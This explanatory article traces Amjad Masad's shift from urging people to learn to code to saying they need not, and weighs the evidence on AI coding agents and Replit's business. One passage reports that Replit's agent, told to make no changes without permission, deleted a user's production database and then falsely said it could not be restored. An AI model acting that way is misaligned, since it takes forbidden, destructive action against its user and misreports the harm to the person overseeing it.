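# Amjad Masad on learning to code and the future of software work

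## What Masad said, and how his advice changed

Amjad Masad is the chief executive of Replit, an American company whose website lets people make software by describing what they want to an AI system. He spent about fifteen years trying to make programming easier to learn, but in March 2025 he said he no longer thought people should learn to code. Alongside this advice, he has forecast that a billion people will make software and that companies will need fewer programmers.

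Masad grew up in Amman, Jordan, learned a little programming at seven or eight, and as a teenager sold software for managing internet cafés, according to Platformer's August 2026 interview, *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*. In 2011 he became the first engineer at Codecademy, an online programming school for beginners. He then ran infrastructure at Facebook for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and helped create React Native, a toolkit for building phone apps. He drew the same lesson from both jobs in a June 2026 talk, *Replit Founder and CEO Amjad Masad and PostHog CEO James Hawkins*. Changing one line of an Android app at Facebook could mean waiting fifteen minutes. React Native made the work easier and, by his account, multiplied the number of mobile developers. At Codecademy he saw how few people would put up with lessons. He said "No one likes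 learning to code," so retention at education companies drops to 1% in about two weeks.

Masad founded Replit in 2016 with his wife, the designer Haya Odeh. First Round Review's *Replit's path to product market fit* traces the company to an open-source project for running code in a web browser, which already had a following among student developers by 2011. Beginners could start running code without installing anything. In the research firm Sacra's *Product & Engineering leader at Replit on churn & retention*, one of the company's product and engineering leaders said that students, teachers and early-career engineers were the main users for the first four or five years, and that a small sales team made deals with school districts. Replit Agent, released in September 2024, designs, writes, tests, publishes and hosts an application from a user's typed request. It also changed Replit's customer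 base. The same person told Sacra that the main users are now business people with no technical training.

Some of the argument over Masad's advice depends on how terms are defined. Coding means writing instructions in a programming language by hand, while programming means getting a computer to do what one wants by any means. Code is "a means to program – it's not programming itself", Masad said in spring 2025 in Turing Post's *When Will We Stop Coding?*, where he described AI agents as the next step after punch cards, assembly language, C and JavaScript. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language and writes, runs, tests and corrects the software. Vibe coding, a term coined by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is making software by instructing an AI, with little or no reading of the code. Masad dislikes the term because, he told Platformer, people hear "coding"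 in it and answer that they are not coders.

### 2020 to February 2025: keep learning

In 2020 Masad got early access to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, and wrote about it on Replit's blog. His team had already built a tool that answered questions about a piece of code, and was working on another to fix the small syntax errors that make beginners give up. He thought AI would take the drudgery out of coding and make programming easier to learn. He expected the word "coding" to disappear eventually, because programming would simply mean solving problems with a computer, but "probably not in the near future". Meanwhile, he wrote, "you should still learn how to code and get good at it."

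The 2020 post contains nearly everything in Masad's 2025 position except the timing. He has since told Platformer that in 2020 he described programming as on the verge of being solved. If he meant this post, he remembers it as bolder than it was, because he wrote there that meaningful change was unlikely in the short term.

ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made Masad more emphatic about learning to code. Every's *AI and the Future of Programming* (2023) reports that when an interviewer asked him that April whether he would still want his own children to learn, he said yes. He reasoned that the AI tools of the time augmented programmers rather than automating their work, so each bit of skill went further than before. In a thread that spring, he wrote that the return on learning to code had "10x'd with AI" and linked to a hundred-day Python course on Replit. That summer, in Reach Capital's *Replit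 CEO Amjad Masad on Future of Coding and Taste in AI*, he told startup founders that a little coding had not been enough to make anything useful two or three years earlier, but that a person with the basic syntax and an AI assistant could now build the first version of a product without a technical co-founder.

He also told those founders that coding agents would emerge over the next two years, but he pictured experienced programmers each directing ten or a hundred of them and reviewing the results. He had said at one point that an agent for people who didn't know how to code might not be possible this decade, according to Semafor's *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs*.

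Replit released a coding agent in September 2024. Four days later, Masad demonstrated it in *Now Anyone Can Code*, an episode of Light Cone, a podcast run by the startup investor Y Combinator. He asked for an app that would record his mood each morning alongside the previous day's coffee, alcohol and exercise. The agent proposed a plan, chose the programming tools, wrote the code, set up a database, took a screenshot to check that something had appeared, and asked him to test it. The app worked, but when he asked for a change to one of its charts, the agent added a switch that seemed to do nothing.

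His advice that day matched what the audience had just seen. He said that fully automated software engineering was still far off and that "people should still learn how to code". They would write much less code but would still have to read it and sometimes debug it, because the agent would get them fairly far and then get stuck. He added a rule of thumb, since named Amjad's Law, that the return on learning to code doubles about every six months.

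He was still repeating the rule in February 2025, when Weekly Digest (2025) carried it in a notice for a new interview with him, whose first listed topic was "Why now's the best time to learn to code". The notice also described two careers for the AI era. One was working as close to the machine as possible, on the kind of software that runs rockets, and the other was being a generalist who uses AI to turn an idea into a finished product. In the interview, Creator Economy's *This AI Tool Lets You Build Apps Faster Than Googling*, Masad said that people who build with the agent pick up programming "almost by osmosis" and may take a course later, once they know what programming is for.

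### The March 2025 clip and posts

Less than seven weeks later, Masad reversed himself in an interview on TBPN, a technology talk show. He shared a clip of it on X with the sentence "I no longer think you should learn to code." *Learn to code, ignore AI, then use AI to code even better* (2025), a programmer's reply written on 28 March, reports well over 4.5 million views.

Masad's argument in the clip was more guarded than the sentence he posted above it on X, which gave only his conclusion. He started from a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would soon write nearly all code. If that happened and agents kept improving along their present path, Masad reasoned, "It would be a waste of time to learn how to code." He added that other people could make different predictions, which would lead them to different answers.

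Even as a conditional, the argument also needs agents to get good at finding and fixing their own mistakes, which is presumably what Masad meant by agents getting "better and better". Six months earlier, he had argued that people should learn to code so they could read and repair it, since the agent already did most of the writing. Even if AI wrote all the world's software, that software could still have faults that only someone who can read code could find.

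NDTV's *Replit CEO Explains Why Learning To Code Is Pointless In AI Era*, a widely read version of the clip, muddles what Masad recommended instead of learning to code. It quotes him as saying "I would say kind of learn a bit of coding", followed by advice to learn how to think, break down problems and communicate clearly with people and machines. He therefore seems to tell people both to skip coding and to learn some. In a fuller transcript, the words "even a year ago" come first, which makes learning a bit of coding his old advice and the rest his new advice. The fuller wording is more believable because it agrees with the "no longer" in his own post, and because Slashdot's *No Longer Think You Should Learn To Code* (2025) lists thinking, breaking down problems and communicating as his recommendations, but not coding.

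Many programmers objected, and Masad answered in a follow-up post. *Learn to code, ignore AI, then use AI to code even better* treats the post as a dismissal because it described the reaction as "cope", internet slang for a story people tell themselves to avoid an unwelcome fact. In the gentler wording that NDTV reproduces, Masad wrote that he understood the cope and that the conclusion had been hard for him to reach too, after years spent popularising coding. He called it a "bittersweet realization", according to Slashdot. He acknowledged "obvious domain exceptions", which he did not list, but wrote that "the trend is hard to miss."

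### Who should still learn

Masad gave the list in interviews over the following weeks. He told Turing Post that some engineers would still need to write code, especially where the work calls for precision and provability (showing by formal proof that a program does what it should). He said coding was also still useful for anyone going into computer science, but everyone else who wanted to build applications could do without it. He had once expected agents to take over in five or ten years, and now thought it would take "maybe two".

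Masad went further in about May 2025. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Perfect Substrate for AGI, with Replit CEO Amjad Masad*, he described the March remark as "partially taken out of context, partially overstated by me". The second half of that description is fairer than the first, because he had picked the clip and written the sentence above it himself.

Then he restated the claim: "You don't have to learn to code in order to build things". This is much weaker than calling it a waste of time, because people can benefit from a skill they don't need. He kept the stronger version for entrepreneurs, recommending that they skip learning to code and start making things, with AI doing the design and marketing too. He said that someone who wanted to join Replit and work on distributed file systems, which spread data across many machines, should study algorithms, data structures and distributed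 systems. Engineers who build consumer-facing products would increasingly need less of a computer science degree. He also thought it would be a while before AI was good at embedded systems, the software inside devices, or before anyone was comfortable letting it write code for NASA.

Most of this matches the two careers in the February notice, including the rockets. The exceptions he made after the reversal were for people he had already singled out, so he had changed only his advice to everybody else.

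By 2026 he allowed fewer exceptions. In April he appeared on the venture capital podcast 20VC, in the episode *Replit CEO on Why Coding Models Are Plateauing* (2026), and discussed whether students should still study computer science. He said they should only if they feel drawn to it "like a fly drawn to a light", according to Business Insider's *Replit's CEO says it's dumb to study computer science*. He said people entered the field in the early 2000s because computers fascinated them. Later, in his view, it became the easiest industry to make money in and university departments grew, but AI has now closed that easy route. He said those with a real interest could still go into machine learning at a large AI lab or "a company like ours". He added that data structures and algorithms would not change, and that the industry would always need people who understand what lies underneath.

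In 2025 Masad treated computer science students as having a clear reason to learn to code, but a year later he was asking whether most of them should be studying computer science at all. He didn't withdraw his earlier advice by asking this, since a computer science degree teaches more than coding.

### Why he changed his mind

Masad has explained the change several times, and his accounts differ on when it happened. He told Turing Post that he first felt it in July or August 2024, when Replit Agent began to work in testing. He described "cognitive dissonance" and said he had not wanted to embrace the idea fully because he had built his identity around coding literacy. If this account is right, he already had doubts when he told the Light Cone audience to keep learning, and he still had them for months afterwards.

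In this account, the doubts faded as the agent became able to work alone for longer. The first demonstration he saw, in March 2024, ran for thirty to ninety seconds before going "totally off the rails", as he recalled in *Replit Founder and CEO Amjad Masad and PostHog CEO James Hawkins*. The first released version managed two or three minutes and the second about fifteen. He hoped the third would reach an hour, and from there he could imagine an agent that spent a day or two on a problem, much as a person would. The third version, which came out in autumn 2025, could run for ten hours by his count, well beyond the hour he had hoped for. But a long run does not guarantee a correct result, and in the same June 2026 talk he said that nobody had yet built a reliable agent.

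He told Platformer a slightly different story in August 2026, placing the turning point in 2025, "when we started getting Opus and the new Claude models", which are AI models made by Anthropic. He found himself building things without looking at the code, and concluded that "You don't need to code anymore." The timing doesn't quite fit, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, two months after his post. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, fits better, and Replit's agent was using it when he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution that spring.

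Better models explain only when Masad's advice changed. He had long thought of code as an obstacle. As a child he was annoyed by the minutiae of programming, which he felt a machine should handle, and at Codecademy he saw that coding suited people with "a high tolerance for pain". He told Platformer that the general population stayed away however easy the company made its lessons. He had valued coding mostly for what people could build with it, rather than as a way of training the mind, so once an agent could do the building he had little reason left to recommend the lessons. He still described the moment as painful, and said that everything he had worked toward was now "kind of moot".

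He also gave a business reason, saying that an entrepreneur has to be honest with himself or "the company would die". *An AI coding company on how computers as we know it will change* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that by January 2025 Replit's agent had already shifted its focus from software developers to people who know very little about coding. A month later, Masad was still telling people to learn to code.

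## Whether people still need to learn to code

"Learning to code" can mean at least four things. The narrowest is learning to write syntax by hand, such as where the brackets go and how to write a loop in Python. The second is learning to read and debug code written by someone else or by an AI. The third is learning how software fits together, such as where an application keeps its data, how one program requests information from another, and how a login stops strangers from seeing a customer's records. The fourth is learning computer science, the underlying theory, which includes algorithms and data structures.

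Masad's advice to people who want to build applications clearly covers syntax, and since March 2025 it has also covered reading and debugging code. He still leaves computer science to people who feel drawn to it. He has said much less about knowing how software fits together, though he relies on that knowledge himself. He told Platformer that Replit had canceled or cut back most of the analytics products it used because some insert themselves into a company's web traffic and store the data on their own servers, while others can read only one source. Nobody needs to write Python to follow that reasoning, but someone who didn't know what a database was could hardly have come up with it.

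Masad's argument for not learning to code rests on three premises: agents will write nearly all code, the people using them won't need to read it, and anyone can learn to think and communicate clearly without coding. If all three are true, most people who want software have little reason to learn to code.

### How much of the code AI writes

Masad started from a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months. After six months, The Information checked the forecast by asking Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, which gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production, the version of a program that customers use. A chatbot's reading of assorted industry surveys is poor evidence for the exact figures, but the true share was evidently far below 90%.

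Anthropic itself reached that level within another year. Citing the company's stock market filing, Montoro (2026) reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day that quarter as in 2024. Anthropic didn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. It also didn't disclose how much of Claude's code goes live without human edits. Anthropic is also close to the most favorable case, since it makes the model and uses it heavily. Even so, Masad's first premise looks much stronger than it did in late 2025.

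The same filing describes engineers who increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported a much lower share for research and development than for code. The two percentages measure different things, but together they suggest that Anthropic's staff have handed over writing code much faster than deciding what to do. That is a good reason to stop teaching syntax for its own sake, but a weaker reason to stop teaching people how to judge the resulting code.

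### Whether anyone has to read it

In August 2026 Masad told Platformer that most engineers no longer look at the code. He based this on Replit, his own company, where he said engineers look only when code is about to go live and more of that final review is being automated. Replit's engineers therefore still read code before a mistake can affect customers. A restaurant owner who builds a booking system with Replit Agent can't make the same check.

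This matters most for security. After the March 2025 post, engineers on X and Hacker News told Masad he would get people into trouble because they would build insecure apps. The objection is strong because an insecure app can seem to work. Anyone can see that a chart is broken, but a page that shows a customer's records to any stranger who changes the web address looks the same as a secure one.

Masad replied that "any problem AI could create, AI could solve", and that Replit could build an agent to handle security. By August 2026 he was saying that security was "no longer a big issue", though he then said only that agents were close to being better at writing secure software and scanning it for flaws. A security agent would help people who can't read code. But someone would still have to tell it what the app should keep private, and only the restaurant owner can decide whether the waiters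 should see each other's pay.

Some of the most cited security figures are too old to settle this. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) repeats findings that roughly 40% of AI-generated programs in security-sensitive scenarios were vulnerable, and that people using AI wrote less secure code while feeling more confident. Both findings come from assistants that predate today's coding agents, so the 40% figure can't be used to estimate how often agents write vulnerable code in late 2026. The overconfidence finding is harder to dismiss, because users have more reason to relax as agents improve.

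Replit's agent had its best-known failure in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, had been building an app with it for more than a week and posting about it on X. He told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and was able to.

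Masad said the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund, and Replit began automatically separating development databases, where an agent can experiment, from production databases, which hold real data. The company also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Being able to read code probably wouldn't have saved Lemkin's database. He lacked the separation that Replit added afterward, which an experienced engineer would have wanted before letting an agent near live data. Recognizing that need takes knowledge of how software fits together, but Replit has now built the separation into its product, so later customers are protected without having to learn anything. To that extent the episode supports Masad. But people designed the safeguard, and they did so only after a customer had lost his database.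 Users who can't spot the next missing safeguard have to hope that Replit will.

### Whether clear thinking is enough

Masad wants people to learn to think, break down problems and communicate clearly. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) tests fairly directly whether those skills are enough. The researchers asked 100 students in Zurich to make small web applications by prompting an AI agent. The students could try out each app and ask for changes, but never saw the code. One researcher graded the apps without knowing who had made them. Each student also took tests of computer science and general reasoning, and wrote an essay.

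Students with higher essay grades tended to make better apps, with a correlation of 0.29 between essay grades and app scores (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation for computer science was 0.39. When the researchers adjusted for general reasoning, computer science still predicted the scores, at 0.28, while writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. Writing and computer science together accounted for about 21% of the variation in scores, leaving most of it unexplained.

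The results don't contradict Masad's third premise. The better writers were not significantly better at computer science, so people can evidently learn to communicate clearly without it. His conclusion has less support, because knowing computer science helped even though there was no code to read. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science classes may teach people to break down problems, or give them vocabulary for better prompts. If the first explanation is right, Masad is telling people to skip classes that could teach them a skill he recommends.

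The study can't show that the classes caused the better scores, because students who do well in computer science may differ in other ways. All 100 participants had taken an introductory course, so none was a true beginner. The average score was only about 0.45 out of 1, which left plenty of room for knowledge to help, and there would be less room with a more capable agent.

There is little evidence on people who have never coded. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people with and without programming experience described data problems in plain language to an AI model and to another person. The programmers did modestly better, but how people explained the problems mattered more, including whether they gave plenty of examples. That result supports Masad's view, since people can learn to give examples without taking a programming course.

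Other work leaves open how novices and experts compare. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, drew on 144 sources to examine differences by audience and task. It recorded which audience each source addressed but reported no finding on how novices and experts differ. *Vibe coding* (2025) concluded from about eight and a half hours of video that expertise is "essential", but its researchers acknowledged that they had studied no one without it.

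### Learning by building

Masad has said that people who build with an agent pick up programming along the way. A randomized experiment by two Anthropic researchers gives some reason to doubt this. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without AI help. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year. They completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz on the library.

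PPC Land reported that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand coders' score, though many accounts call it "17% lower". The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the AI. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, close to the hand coders' average, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were more interested in learning.

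The participants were all programmers learning a tool made for programmers, so the experiment can't show whether a shop owner needs to code. It does suggest that someone who hands everything to an agent is unlikely to learn much, though many may not mind. In a survey reported in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers agreed more strongly than any other group that vibe coding let them build software they couldn't otherwise have built, with novice programmers close behind. The non-developers were less likely than the novices to use it to learn new languages or tools.

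Giving up some understanding of the code for speed can be worthwhile. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but median correctness on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. Someone who needs an app by Friday would probably accept that, but someone who has to maintain the app for ten years might not.

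*Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) accepts that engineers can leave rote syntax to AI, but argues that students still need a strong understanding of how software works. Students have traditionally developed and practiced that understanding by writing code. The four kinds of knowledge may therefore be easier to separate at work than in a classroom, and a course that drops syntax would need another way to teach the rest.

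### Amjad's Law

Amjad's Law is Masad's claim that the return on learning a little code doubles every six months. He explained it on Light Cone with the example of a beginner who, in 2020, would get stuck configuring or publishing an app. ChatGPT could get the same person much further in 2023, he said, and agents further still in 2024. According to Refound's *Amjad Masad*, which summarizes another podcast interview, the skills he had in mind included prompting an AI and reading code, so the law does little to support memorizing syntax.

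The law could have been right at first and then stopped being right. Suppose an agent produces a usable app 10% of the time for someone who can't code, and 60% of the time for someone who can, because they can get it unstuck. Knowing how to code then adds 50 percentage points. If the agent improves until it succeeds 95% of the time for the person who can't code and 97% for the person who can, knowing how to code adds only 2 points, even though the coder succeeds more often than before.

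A doubling law measured this way must soon break down. If coding adds 2 points at the start and the benefit doubles every six months, it reaches 64 points after two and a half years. The next doubling would take it to 128, which is impossible. Masad told Platformer that his law had been "true up to a point", and this example shows one way it could stop holding.

So he could have believed the law in 2024 and rejected the advice based on it in 2025 without contradicting himself. It is unclear whether agents had actually become that good. He has published no measurements of either the rise or the fall, and he said in June 2026 that nobody had yet built a reliable agent, which is hard to reconcile with anything like 95%.

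Two points also matter a great deal for an app that handles payroll, though little for one that tracks someone's mood. A user who can't code may not know which apps are in the 5% that failed.

### Ng and Silin

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and co-founder of the online course company Coursera, made the best-known case for learning to code about two weeks before Masad's post. In *Learn the Language of Software*, Ng (2025) predicted that people would look back on advice against learning programming as "some of the worst career advice ever given". He quoted an opponent, the late Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, who had expected programming to die out as an occupation. Ng noted that programming became easier when keyboards replaced punch cards, and argued that each such step made it a better time to start.

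Masad tells much the same history as Ng but draws the opposite lesson. They disagree partly over what counts as coding. Ng includes "getting AI to code for you", and by that definition Replit's customers are coders, and Masad wants many more of them. Both men also have products to sell, and Ng's letter recommends one of his company's courses on building apps with coding agents.

They do disagree about whether people need to understand code to direct an AI well. Ng described getting worse pictures from Midjourney, an image generator, than a collaborator who had studied art history and could name styles and palettes. He thinks knowing some code helps people direct a coding agent in the same way. According to Thorgeirsson and colleagues, an earlier analysis of novices' prompts by Lucchetti and colleagues found that the information in a prompt mattered most and that swapping vague words for precise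 ones made little difference. That counts against Ng. But wrong words that changed the meaning did cause failures, such as "print" (show a value on the screen) instead of "return" (pass it back to the program), and a non-coder could easily make that mistake.

Masad can answer Ng with his claim that AI can solve the problems it creates. An agent can ask what the user meant, show a working version and change it, so the user doesn't have to word the request correctly the first time. This works best when the mistake is visible. If a program adds tax twice for customers in one region, the mistake can go unnoticed unless the agent asks about that case or the user tests it.

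Kyrylo Silin, a web developer with more than 15 years of experience, answered Masad in *Learn to code, ignore AI, then use AI to code even better*. Silin uses AI every day and finds that it makes him more productive. His main objection is that people become dependent on it. He argued that people who rely on AI understand less of what they are doing, so the companies that sell it gain more control over them and can charge more. If regulators banned AI tomorrow, he would go back to coding without it, more slowly, while someone who had only ever vibe coded would be stuck.

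Masad could answer concerns about dependence on AI better by pointing out that customers can switch suppliers than by recommending more AI. He told Turing Post that Replit's agent builds with open-source languages and tools, so the applications run on practically any Linux computer. Replit also offers models from competing companies. A customer unhappy with one supplier could take the code elsewhere and have another agent maintain it. This wouldn't help if every supplier raised its prices, or if all the agents failed on the same problem.

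### Whether not coding is an advantage

By March 2026 Masad was saying that lacking a coding background was becoming an advantage for entrepreneurs. Noqta's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad* traces the claim to an interview with the venture capital firm a16z. The claim goes well beyond saying that founders can do without coding, because it implies that knowing how to code holds them back.

A programmer could do worse than a non-coder by spending days tidying code that no customer will ever see, or by distrusting an agent that would have done the job well. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* describes a randomized study in which experienced programmers worked about 19% slower with AI. But the study compared programmers using early-2025 tools with programmers working without them, on large projects they already knew well. It included no non-coders, so it doesn't show whether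 they would have done better.

Three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers found that an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, and that less experienced developers gained more. Those larger gains suggest that beginners were catching up, but don't show that they were ahead. In the Zurich study, people who knew more computer science made better apps. None of this research followed entrepreneurs, so Masad could still be right about them, but the closest evidence suggests otherwise.

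It is easier to believe the weaker claim that people who know their trade can make useful software without learning to code. One of the customers Masad described to Turing Post manages Airbnb properties and runs his whole back office on software he made with Replit. He knows which chores waste his time, and he no longer has to explain them to a programmer. But his advantage comes from knowing his trade, and he would still have it if he could code. It may not last against other property managers because, as Silin put it, if you can vibe code, "so can everyone else."

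Masad's own favorite example has the same problem, because he already had some thirty years of programming experience. He told Platformer that he had used AI to train a chess program that plays at a rating of about 1,700 against people, although he doesn't know how to build a neural network from scratch. He compared the AI to a brilliant but sloppy intern who is bad at ideas and whom he has to direct.

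## A billion software makers and Replit's business

Masad was talking about a billion developers long before Replit had an agent. David Cahn, an investor who backed the company, interviewed him around early 2025 for Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers* and recalled hearing the idea when they first met about five years earlier. Masad said the slides he used to raise Replit's first money, in 2015, laid out a plan to build a website for hobbyists, learners and teachers, gather data on how they programmed, and use it to train AI models. The resulting tool would be powerful enough to attract many more people, who would "learn how to code, make things and deploy them" (publish them for others to use).

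The billion were therefore going to learn to code, with AI helping them along. Masad has since dropped the lessons and kept the number.

### Why a billion

Masad thinks software tools became needlessly complicated. As a teenager he could build an application and its database in Visual Basic, a Microsoft tool, pack everything into one file and sell it. Years later, a beginner making a web application might spend days just setting up the tools. He blamed this partly on open-source software, because separate groups made the pieces and nobody designed how they would fit together. Replit would choose the pieces for its users.

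Some of that complexity is useful, though. A program from the Visual Basic era might run on one person's computer, while a web application may serve thousands of strangers and must keep their records separate. An agent can do this work for the user, but someone still has to get it right, as was clear when Replit's agent deleted a customer's database.

Masad also objects to how companies divide up work. A product manager writes a specification, a designer draws it, an engineer builds it, and others release it, market it and study how people use it. He compares this to a factory line and would rather have generalists who can solve a whole problem. For example, a salesperson with an idea for finding customers could build an agent to try it, or make a prototype during a call. He says such examples came from real customers.

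Masad told Platformer that other customers build something for their colleagues, the colleagues ask for more features, and someone with another job ends up as "a full-time software developer". He said people should be able to set up an agent that collects the requests and maintains the software, while the owner swipes left or right on each proposed feature. He then made the stronger claim that "maintenance is no longer an issue".

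His other reason is that the internet concentrated wealth in Silicon Valley when it could have spread that wealth more widely. He told Sequoia about a computer science student in rural India who had no laptop and learned to code on an Android phone through Replit's app. An American building a recruiting app got stuck and hired the student through Replit's marketplace for small jobs. By Masad's account, the student earned more than his whole family would make in a year.

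This is a good argument for cheap access to programming tools, but it does little to show that people no longer need to code. The student earned the money because he could code and the American needed help. Today the American would probably ask an agent. Masad acknowledged that the student was selling his labor, and said that others might build companies. They might, but they would have to find customers, which is harder than finding a bug in someone else's app.

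Masad also expects people to make software better suited to their own communities. When he worked at Facebook, the company redesigned its photo pages around vertical scrolling, and usage fell. Most people using the site on a computer had small laptops with short, wide screens, unlike the MacBooks Facebook's staff had used to design the pages. Someone who owned one of those laptops would have noticed the problem sooner. This argument is stronger than the story about the student because it depends on what people know about their own lives, and agents don't make that knowledge less useful.

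### Who counts as a software creator

Replit uses "software creator" for anyone who makes software, whether or not they can code. The term clearly covers someone who asks Replit Agent for a booking system and opens it to customers, but people who make spreadsheets are harder to classify.

A household budget spreadsheet that recalculates when the rent goes up is a small program, because someone wrote instructions that the computer follows whenever the numbers change. A spreadsheet that only lists phone numbers is not a program. People were making programs like the budget long before AI could help. In 2005 the computer scientists Christopher Scaffidi, Mary Shaw and Brad Myers estimated that by 2012 more than 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets or databases at work, and more than 13 million would describe themselves as programmers. Official projections put the number of professional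 programmers below 3 million.

Masad told Albergotti that about a billion people used spreadsheets, and that anyone who could use one should be able to make software with Replit Agent. If using a spreadsheet counted as making software, there would already be about a billion software makers.

Someone who gets an app from a single prompt and uses it once has also made software. But a billion people who have each done this once would be a much smaller achievement than a billion who make software whenever they need it. Any count of software makers should therefore state the period it covers, such as the past month or year.

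Chatbots are a harder case still. Suppose someone uploads a year of bank statements and asks how much they spent on groceries. The chatbot may write and run a short program to find out. Masad was thinking of cases like this when he told Platformer that "all of AI is vibe coding at this point". But the user only asked for a number, never saw the program and probably can't run it again next year, so it is wrong to call them a software creator.

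A sensible definition of a software maker would include anyone who sets out to make a program and ends up with one they can run again. It covers the budget and the app made from a single prompt, but not the list of phone numbers or the question about groceries.

### How close the world is to a billion

A billion people is about 12% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion. Masad told Platformer that the technology had been open only to the 0.5% of people who could afford a computer science degree. That is about 41 million people, so reaching a billion would mean multiplying the group by about 24. His 0.5% probably undercounts people who can program, since many of them have no such degree. In the same interview he praised a fitness instructor who learned a little coding at Codecademy and built an app that earned $10,000 a month.

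Replit says more than 50 million people build on its platform. That is 5% of the goal of a billion, and already more than Masad's 41 million. It is unclear how recently someone must have built something to be counted, so the total could include many students who did a class exercise years ago and never came back.

If every chatbot user counts as a software creator, the world has already passed the goal of a billion. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include users of products other than ChatGPT. Many of them will have asked for a recipe or help with an email, with no code involved.

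It would be more useful to know how many people finish something, publish it and keep using it. Masad told Sequoia that in tests of the agent's second version, new users were twice as likely to publish an app as with the first, and heavy users five or six times as likely. He didn't give the underlying rates, so the share of new users who publish could have risen from 2% to 4%, or from 30% to 60%. He also said that people who publish are ten times as likely to stay with Replit. Publishing may help keep them, but people with a serious project are more likely both to publish and to stay.

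Abdulhussein (2026) writes in *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* that Replit hosts hundreds of millions of projects. That is an average of at least four for each of its 50 million users, but a project can be anything from a working business to three lines of Python. In January 2025, four months after the agent's release, Masad told Albergotti that he didn't think any app made with it had yet "gained tremendous traction". Agents have improved a lot since then, so his remark is weak evidence about 2026.

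### "We don't care about professional coders anymore"

Semafor put this remark in a headline in January 2025. Masad was describing the customers Replit wanted, not saying whether anyone should still employ programmers, though out of context the remark sounds like contempt for them. Albergotti had asked whether Replit was now the place for professional coders to go. Masad said no, then talked about the size of the market. He said desktop interfaces had increased the number of computer users from 10 million to a billion, and phones had increased it to 5 billion.

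Replit had good reason to want different customers. It laid off staff in May 2024, partly to save money, and more people left afterward, shrinking the company from 130 employees to about 65. Masad put the best remaining employees on the agent. By January 2025, revenue had grown fivefold in about six months. Masad told Albergotti that earlier growth had mostly added users, whereas the new customers were spending money.

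The agent also overturned the 2015 plan. Replit had trained and released small coding models, and expected its records of how people programmed to give it an advantage. Then Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could write thousands of words of working code in one go, and Replit's agent worked without any of those records. Replit gave up on building its own model, though it still planned to use its data to adjust other companies' models.

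Replit's competitors could use Claude too, so Replit had to offer something else. Masad pointed to the work that comes after the code is written. Someone who paid for Claude directly would still have to rent a server and install the right tools, and by that stage "most people are just gone". Replit sets up the database, runs the code and publishes the app with one click. If the user undoes a change, Replit restores the database along with the code. Masad told Sequoia that Cursor, a popular AI code editor, helps with the code and Vercel, a hosting company, helps with the hosting, but customers of either must arrange the rest themselves.

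Masad acknowledged to Albergotti that this advantage was "not a durable moat" and only a head start. A well-funded rival can build a publish button too. Replit is most useful to people who can't set up a server, so its best customers are the people who Masad says don't need to learn to code.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

The companies that make the models Replit uses have since become a bigger threat. In June 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* reported that customers were worried about Anthropic launching competing apps. Anthropic sells its own coding agent and design tool, and OpenAI has a coding agent called Codex. A supplier can also stop selling to a customer. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to stop supplying Cursor directly that November, after the rocket company SpaceX bought Cursor.

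Replit has protected itself by using several model suppliers. According to Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026), it has automatically chosen a model for each task since August 2026, based on quality, speed and cost. That month Masad told Platformer that Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was now "a better designer than Claude".

Replit also moved closer to OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*, reported that the two companies had jointly announced Free Mode, which lets subscribers do simple work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna without using up their monthly allowance and passes harder tasks to other models. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, said an 80% cut in Luna's price had made Free Mode possible, and called it "the first of many launches" with OpenAI. Despite its name, Free Mode requires a subscription costing at least $20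 a month, which would be a lot for the student in India.

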